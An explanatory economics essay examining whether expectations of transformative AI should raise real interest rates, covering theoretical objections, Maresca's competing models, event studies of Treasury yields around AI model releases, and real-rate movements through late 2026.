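The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. Nicholas Decker challenges this assumption in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in January 2025. He argues that economic growth gives people more of what they already buy, but also improves those goods and creates new ones. If a dollar will buy much better things in ten years than it does now, people may want to save more, and rates could fall as AI approaches.

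Halperin credits a version of this argument to the economist Philip Trammell, whose example is a warrior in Genghis Khan's army who had little use for an extra dollar because all he could buy was another horse. Halperin considers this one of the two or three best objections to his thesis but does not think it outweighs everything else. Past growth also brought new goods, and interest rates still tended to be higher when growth was faster. And if everyone is rich after transformative AI, they will be able to afford life extension and other new goods without having saved for them.

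The second reply is stronger because what matters is how much one more dollar would add. After ten years of 30% annual growth, with σ = 1, new goods would have to make that dollar about 14 times as useful to cancel the effect of greater wealth, even though people would already have bought the new goods they most wanted. This is hard to rule out because economists don't know how much of past growth came from new goods rather than more of the old ones. The reply also fails for anyone whose own income does not grow.

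### Would people facing extinction spend more?

Some commenters doubted the other half of the argument, that fear of extinction would raise rates. One compared the situation to a card game in which a losing player should play as if the remaining cards can still save him. Likewise, people who think extinction is likely might keep planning for survival, and those who spent everything would be badly off if they survived.

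The analogy is imperfect because a card player cares only about the final result, whereas people enjoy what they spend today whatever happens later. In the standard model, people plan for survival but give it less weight as it becomes less likely. It is unclear whether real people would behave this way, because the studies of life expectancy concern private risks, not a danger shared by everyone. Halperin gave one example involving AI on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. His colleague Anton Korinek and Korinek's wife had told an interviewer that they were putting less into their children's college fund. But Halperin added that other people in San Francisco talk about saving more because they are so uncertain about what is coming.

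### Workers who fear for their wages

Economists call this second response precautionary saving. Suppose that σ is 1, ρ is 1% and a worker's spending will rise by 30% next year on average. There is a 10% chance that AI takes her job and her spending falls by four-fifths; otherwise it rises by 42%. Compared with a dollar today, an extra dollar next year would be worth $5 to her in the bad case, about 70 cents in the good one and $1.13 on average. She would therefore lend at an interest rate as low as −11%. If the 30% rise were certain, she would require 31%.

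The result depends on incomplete markets, meaning that people cannot insure against every risk. If this worker could buy insurance that paid out when AI took her job, she could spend 30% more in either case, and the rate would return to 31%. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) sets out the general mechanism in a two-period example. Households that give more weight to bad outcomes save more, which increases the supply of capital and lowers the interest rate.

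Shares in AI companies might provide some of the missing insurance, but many of the assets that would gain most are privately held. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), an AI-generated paper with a mostly human-written preface, models investors who fear that AI will displace them and cannot buy private AI capital. In the model, they pay a premium for listed AI stocks instead.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish anticipated part of this objection in 2023. They replied that asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors, so if only a small elite becomes very rich, its wish to spend early will largely determine interest rates. They also thought that growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting the whole economy. Halperin later gave an example in which AI makes a few people rich in 2030. Fear of unemployment might depress rates until then, but from 2030 to 2035 they would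 reflect the rapidly rising spending of the rich. A ten-year rate set in 2025 averages the two periods, so it should still be high.

The example assumes that the new rich spend their gains. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) assumes the opposite. In its model, AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a lot, and over time their saving lowers the interest rate. A wealth-weighted average can therefore imply higher or lower interest rates, depending on whether the wealthy spend or save.

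### Maresca's two models

Caleb Maresca of New York University has built models with both results. In the first, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for ownership of AI. When transformative AI arrives, growth jumps to 30% and AI does all the work that people used to do. The wages for that work go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns on that day. The parameter λ sets how strongly the share depends on capital. At λ = 0 every household gets an equal share, at λ = 1 a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour, and higher values favour the rich further.

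Households can hold capital or lend to one another through bonds, but only capital counts towards their share. It thus earns a normal return plus a chance of capturing future wages, and bonds have to pay enough to compete. In simplified form:

bond rate ≈ return on capital + p × λ × (value of future wages ÷ capital)

Here p is the chance that AI arrives next year. If bonds paid less than this, every household would borrow as much as it could to buy capital. The last term can be large even when p is small, because the prize is a share of all future wages.

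All households in the model are identical, so they all save more and nobody gets ahead. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. The extra saving reduces the return on capital, but the contest to get ahead keeps bond rates high. He calculated starting rates from two sets of forecasts, Cotra's and Metaculus's. The Metaculus forecasts gave a higher chance of early arrival.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
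|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

If this model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence against short timelines than Chow and colleagues claimed, and one-year rates are evidence too. But in the model, households save about 80% of output at the start, which Maresca concedes is extreme. The high bond rate also depends on excluding bonds from the contest. If bonds counted towards a household's share as capital does, they would pay the same return as capital, and heavy saving drives that return down.

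The abstract of his later paper, which the blog reprinted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reports the reverse. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, widens from 6% to over 20%. The effect on bond yields is negative but small at every maturity, even if AI spreads very quickly.

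In this model, some households live on wages and have no access to risky capital. When AI threatens their wages, they save more. The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca calling this "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Because these households can save only in safe assets, they accept lower and lower rates on them.

The sign of the effect depends on what a model assumes about access to capital. In the first model, everyone can buy the asset that protects them from AI, and bonds must compete with it. In the second, the people who most need protection can buy only bonds or something similar. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Real economies contain both kinds of household, and the net effect depends on how much money each kind has and how worried it is. Chow and colleagues are right that wealth matters more than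 the number of people, which favours the first model, but for its result to hold, the people with most of the wealth would also have to want bonds less than they do now.

### Wrong prices or the wrong instrument

Some of these objections imply that markets are wrong. If believers have too little capital, or can't wait long enough for a bet to pay off, bond prices don't reflect what the best-informed people know. Rates should then rise once enough investors are convinced, and a short seller who can hold out until then will profit. The argument that money loses its value too soon also implies that markets are wrong, since it explains why people who see the error don't trade on it.

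The arguments from new goods and precautionary saving, like Maresca's later model, instead imply that bonds are the wrong asset to read timelines from. Rates might be low even if every investor expected transformative AI within ten years, and shorting bonds would then lose money even for someone whose forecast was correct. A very large equity premium would be a better sign of such beliefs, but economists have to estimate it, whereas anyone can look up a bond yield.

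This second group of objections applies mostly to booms, because nobody needs savings to replace lost wages or buy new goods after humanity is extinct. Low rates are therefore harder to dismiss as evidence against extinction, unless extinction would come too suddenly for markets to react or people who expected it would keep saving as usual.

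## What markets have done since 2022

Chow and colleagues' argument implies that bond yields should rise when investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought, whereas Maresca's later model implies a small fall. Andrews and Farboodi ran an event study, comparing price moves around the releases of major AI models with moves at other times, and found that long-term yields fell around the releases.

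### Yields around AI releases

The July 2026 version of the study covers models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Outside experts had access to some of these models before the public did, so Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it. They repeated the analysis with 30 days on each side. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025, so many windows overlap. In their regression, Andrews and Farboodi assume that the effects of two releases add up on days that fall in both windows.

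At some maturities yields fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. Inflation reports, wars and central bank meetings also move yields, so this could be a coincidence. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and ran the same analysis on each set. The p-value is roughly how often random dates produce a change at least as extreme as the real one.

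This test assumes that labs do not time their releases in response to one another. A second test, which drops that assumption, keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction. Because the shifts require yield data from well after each release, Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out releases after early July 2025.

They also split the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI changed around each one. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The p-values below correct for testing many bonds at once.

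| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fall in yields is concentrated in the 17 releases that looked like good news about AI progress, and the evidence is weaker in the longer windows, which include more unrelated news. Over 15 days, yields tended to fall more when a forecast moved further towards the present, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds. This relation was not significant over 30 days.

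Leaving out any one release made little difference. Leaving out two or three never reversed the result for the 17, though some combinations made it statistically insignificant. The result for long-term bonds also held up when Andrews and Farboodi drew the random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions or technology conferences. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more around the releases than around random dates. This is odd, because AI news important enough to move the Treasury market might be expected to move the share price of the leading AI chip maker.

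### Why good news might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the fall with a standard model in which people can insure against every risk. In this model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points.

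They call these numbers surprisingly large, and the second is very hard to believe. The yearly probability must have started at 2.93% or higher to fall by 2.93 points, which means at least a 59% chance over 30 years. The 30-year real rate was about 1.6% at the time, so without AI it would have had to be below −1%.

They also have direct evidence that extreme outcomes are not the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. At longer maturities, however, the ratio did change.

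Taken literally, the other interpretation is that investors expected slower growth after learning that AI was advancing faster. That seems strange, so several economists have looked for other explanations. Maresca suggests that worried wage earners would buy more bonds on good news about AI, and Caballero suggests that wealthy savers would. In Caballero's model, the resulting low interest rates also help to support high share prices and more investment. His account is more optimistic than Maresca's because it allows most people to expect to be better off.

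Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending does not. Under the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of existing debt and, if investors fully priced this in, lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over 15 days. By their estimates, a rise in expected growth of just over 0.01 percentage points would explain that fall.

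The mechanism is plausible, but other prices do not fit it well. If the debt had become safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the 17 good-news releases, so the fall was not specific to government debt. The mechanism also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

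None of these accounts explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 disappointing releases may not have been bad news. Metaculus also asks whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, and that probability fell around only one of the 13 releases and rose slightly on average. Most of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because by autumn 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

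### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that their developers do not release the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, whose weights anyone can download, from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open models. Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

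This makes it harder to treat the fall as a response to AI progress in general, since open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the gains to go to different people, or that open models lead more companies to borrow for their own computing equipment. The timing could also be a coincidence. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend; the difference between open and closed releases was better supported. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, though that split matters most in Andrews and Farboodi's newer sample.

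Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results do suggest that bond investors react to something about AI, but it is hard to tell what. Around releases of closed models, yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts.

### What AI companies' spending implies

The companies building data centres reveal their expectations through their spending. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that the AI sector's productivity would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 for this spending to break even. They also allow for up to two more jumps of the same size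 by 2030, and a 4% chance of another in each later year. Under these assumptions, AI adds between 5% and 58% to GDP by 2030, depending on the number of jumps, and expected growth in the very long run is about 7% a year.

Despite this, the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about three points. The jumps are rare, so cautious investors weigh the years without one heavily. The result depends on how cautious they are. With risk aversion of 3, and AI making up the whole economy, the rate rises from 3.63% to 4.16%. With risk aversion of 1, it rises by almost two points. Wachter and Wachter add that safer government debt could cancel 0.2 to 0.4 points of the increase.

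A half-point rise could easily go unnoticed in the bond market, so expectations of 7% growth may be compatible with the real rates of recent years. But the model assumes that the companies are right on average about their investments, and their managers may be more optimistic than Treasury buyers. The model also leaves out extinction and sustained growth of 30%.

### Real rates from 2022 to December 2026

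Real rates have risen a good deal since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their post. The monthly average yield on 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds rose from 1.42% in January 2023 to 2.48% that October, fell to 1.93% in September 2024, and rose to 2.73% in May 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*). On 20 August 2026 the yield reached 3.02% (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*), higher than any monthly average since the series began in 2010.

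Ten-year real rates rose later and faster. They averaged 2.04% in May 2026 and 2.64% in September (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*). On 2 December the rate was 2.91%, 1.06 percentage points higher than a year before (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and a few days later it was 2.95% (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

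The 30-year rate was 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years, but Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was within historical norms and no sign of explosive growth soon. He thought something like the late 1990s was quite plausible, with AI companies growing very fast and the whole economy growing somewhat faster. A further rise of a quarter of a point by August is too small to change that interpretation.

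### What pushed rates up

Halperin attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. The timing of the first part of the rise supports this. About two-thirds of the increase between January 2023 and August 2026 had happened by October 2023, and the five big technology companies spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022. The second climb, from September 2024, coincided with a huge increase in their spending, so AI is a more plausible cause of that one.

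The companies have financed part of this spending with debt. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever from a highly rated company, and thought that such borrowing was probably already raising interest rates. In August, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that real yields in the major economies had climbed to their highest levels in more than ten years, while governments and AI companies were issuing more debt. *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007* (Richmond, 2026) also cites both AI spending and federal deficits. Both add to the supply of bonds, so yields alone cannot show how much each has contributed to the rise.

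Monetary policy probably explains much of the latest increase. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026) that the US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate in September for the first time since 2023. EconoTimes reports that in early December traders saw another rise that month as practically certain, although American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Over the previous year, the yield on ordinary two-year Treasuries had risen by 1.34 percentage points and the ten-year yield by 0.96. Shorter-term yields should rise more if investors are mainly revising their forecasts of Federal Reserve policy.

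The ten-year real yield rose slightly more than the ordinary yield over the year, so higher expected inflation does not explain the rise. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, pointed out in September that most of the increase since February was in real rates. In November, the ten-year inflation rate implied by bond prices fell from 2.36% to 2.15%, according to another report on the Chinese site, *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026). Over the same weeks, investors sold AI stocks and worried that higher financing costs would delay spending on data centres, so growing confidence in AI is unlikely to have raised real rates that month.

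Hopes for productivity growth may still have contributed to higher interest rates over the whole period. But heavy borrowing by AI companies raises rates as long as lenders expect to be repaid, even if they expect only a large and profitable new industry. The borrowing is therefore not evidence that investors expect transformative AI.

### How far rates are from the forecasts

The 30-year rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3%. If AI caused the entire rise, the formula that links yields to the probability of transformative AI implies that investors went from ruling it out to giving it about a one-in-three chance within 30 years. If AI caused a quarter of the rise, the chance would be about 10%. The same calculation for the ten-year rate, which was also about 1.6% at the end of 2022, gives at most a 12% chance within ten years, unless something else was holding the rate down.

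Some forecasters expect much more. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

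To compare this with bond yields, assume a 50% chance that growth stays at 2% and a 50% chance of a drastic change in two years, either extinction or the start of 30% growth. If the risk is extinction, a ten-year bond loses half its value, which adds 6.9 percentage points to its yield. If the possible change is a boom, people would have had eight years of 30% growth by the time the bond matures. With σ = 1, a dollar would then be worth about 14% as much to them as it would have been with 2% growth. Given the 50% chance of a boom, the bond loses 43% of its value, and its yield rises by 5.6 points. The actual ten-year real rate, including the part unrelated to AI, is about 2.9%.

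However, these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how fast the economy will grow. Companies would still have to build factories and robots, change how they work and get permits, which could take years. If the 50% chance of a boom began only ten years from now, the ten-year rate would not have to move. The 30-year rate should still rise by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an actual increase of 1.4 points from all causes. A long delay would therefore remove most, but not all, of the conflict between the forecasts and bond yields.

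### What the short would have earned

An investor who followed the advice to bet on higher real rates in January 2023 would have made money. Suppose she sold short $100 of a new 30-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of 1.42% and bought it back on 20 August 2026 at 3.02%. The rise in yields reduces the bond's price to about $71 before adjusting for inflation. The bond's payments grow with consumer prices, so with inflation of 3% a year she pays about $79 to buy it back. She also owes the bond's lender about $5 in interest, which leaves a profit of about $15.

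Her profit then depends heavily on interest and fees. If she earns 4% a year, after fees, on the $100 from the sale, her profit doubles to about $30 over three and a half years. If her broker keeps that interest and charges her 1% a year to borrow the bond, she makes about $12.

Her timing was also lucky. The monthly average rate never fell below its January 2023 level, so she would not have faced large losses along the way. Someone who opened the same position in October 2023 would have seen the rate fall by half a percentage point and paid fees until it recovered in January 2025.

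She would have earned the same profit if deficits or the Federal Reserve had caused the whole rise, so the profit does not show that she was right about AI. An investor who expected either of those causes and had no view on AI could have made the same trade.
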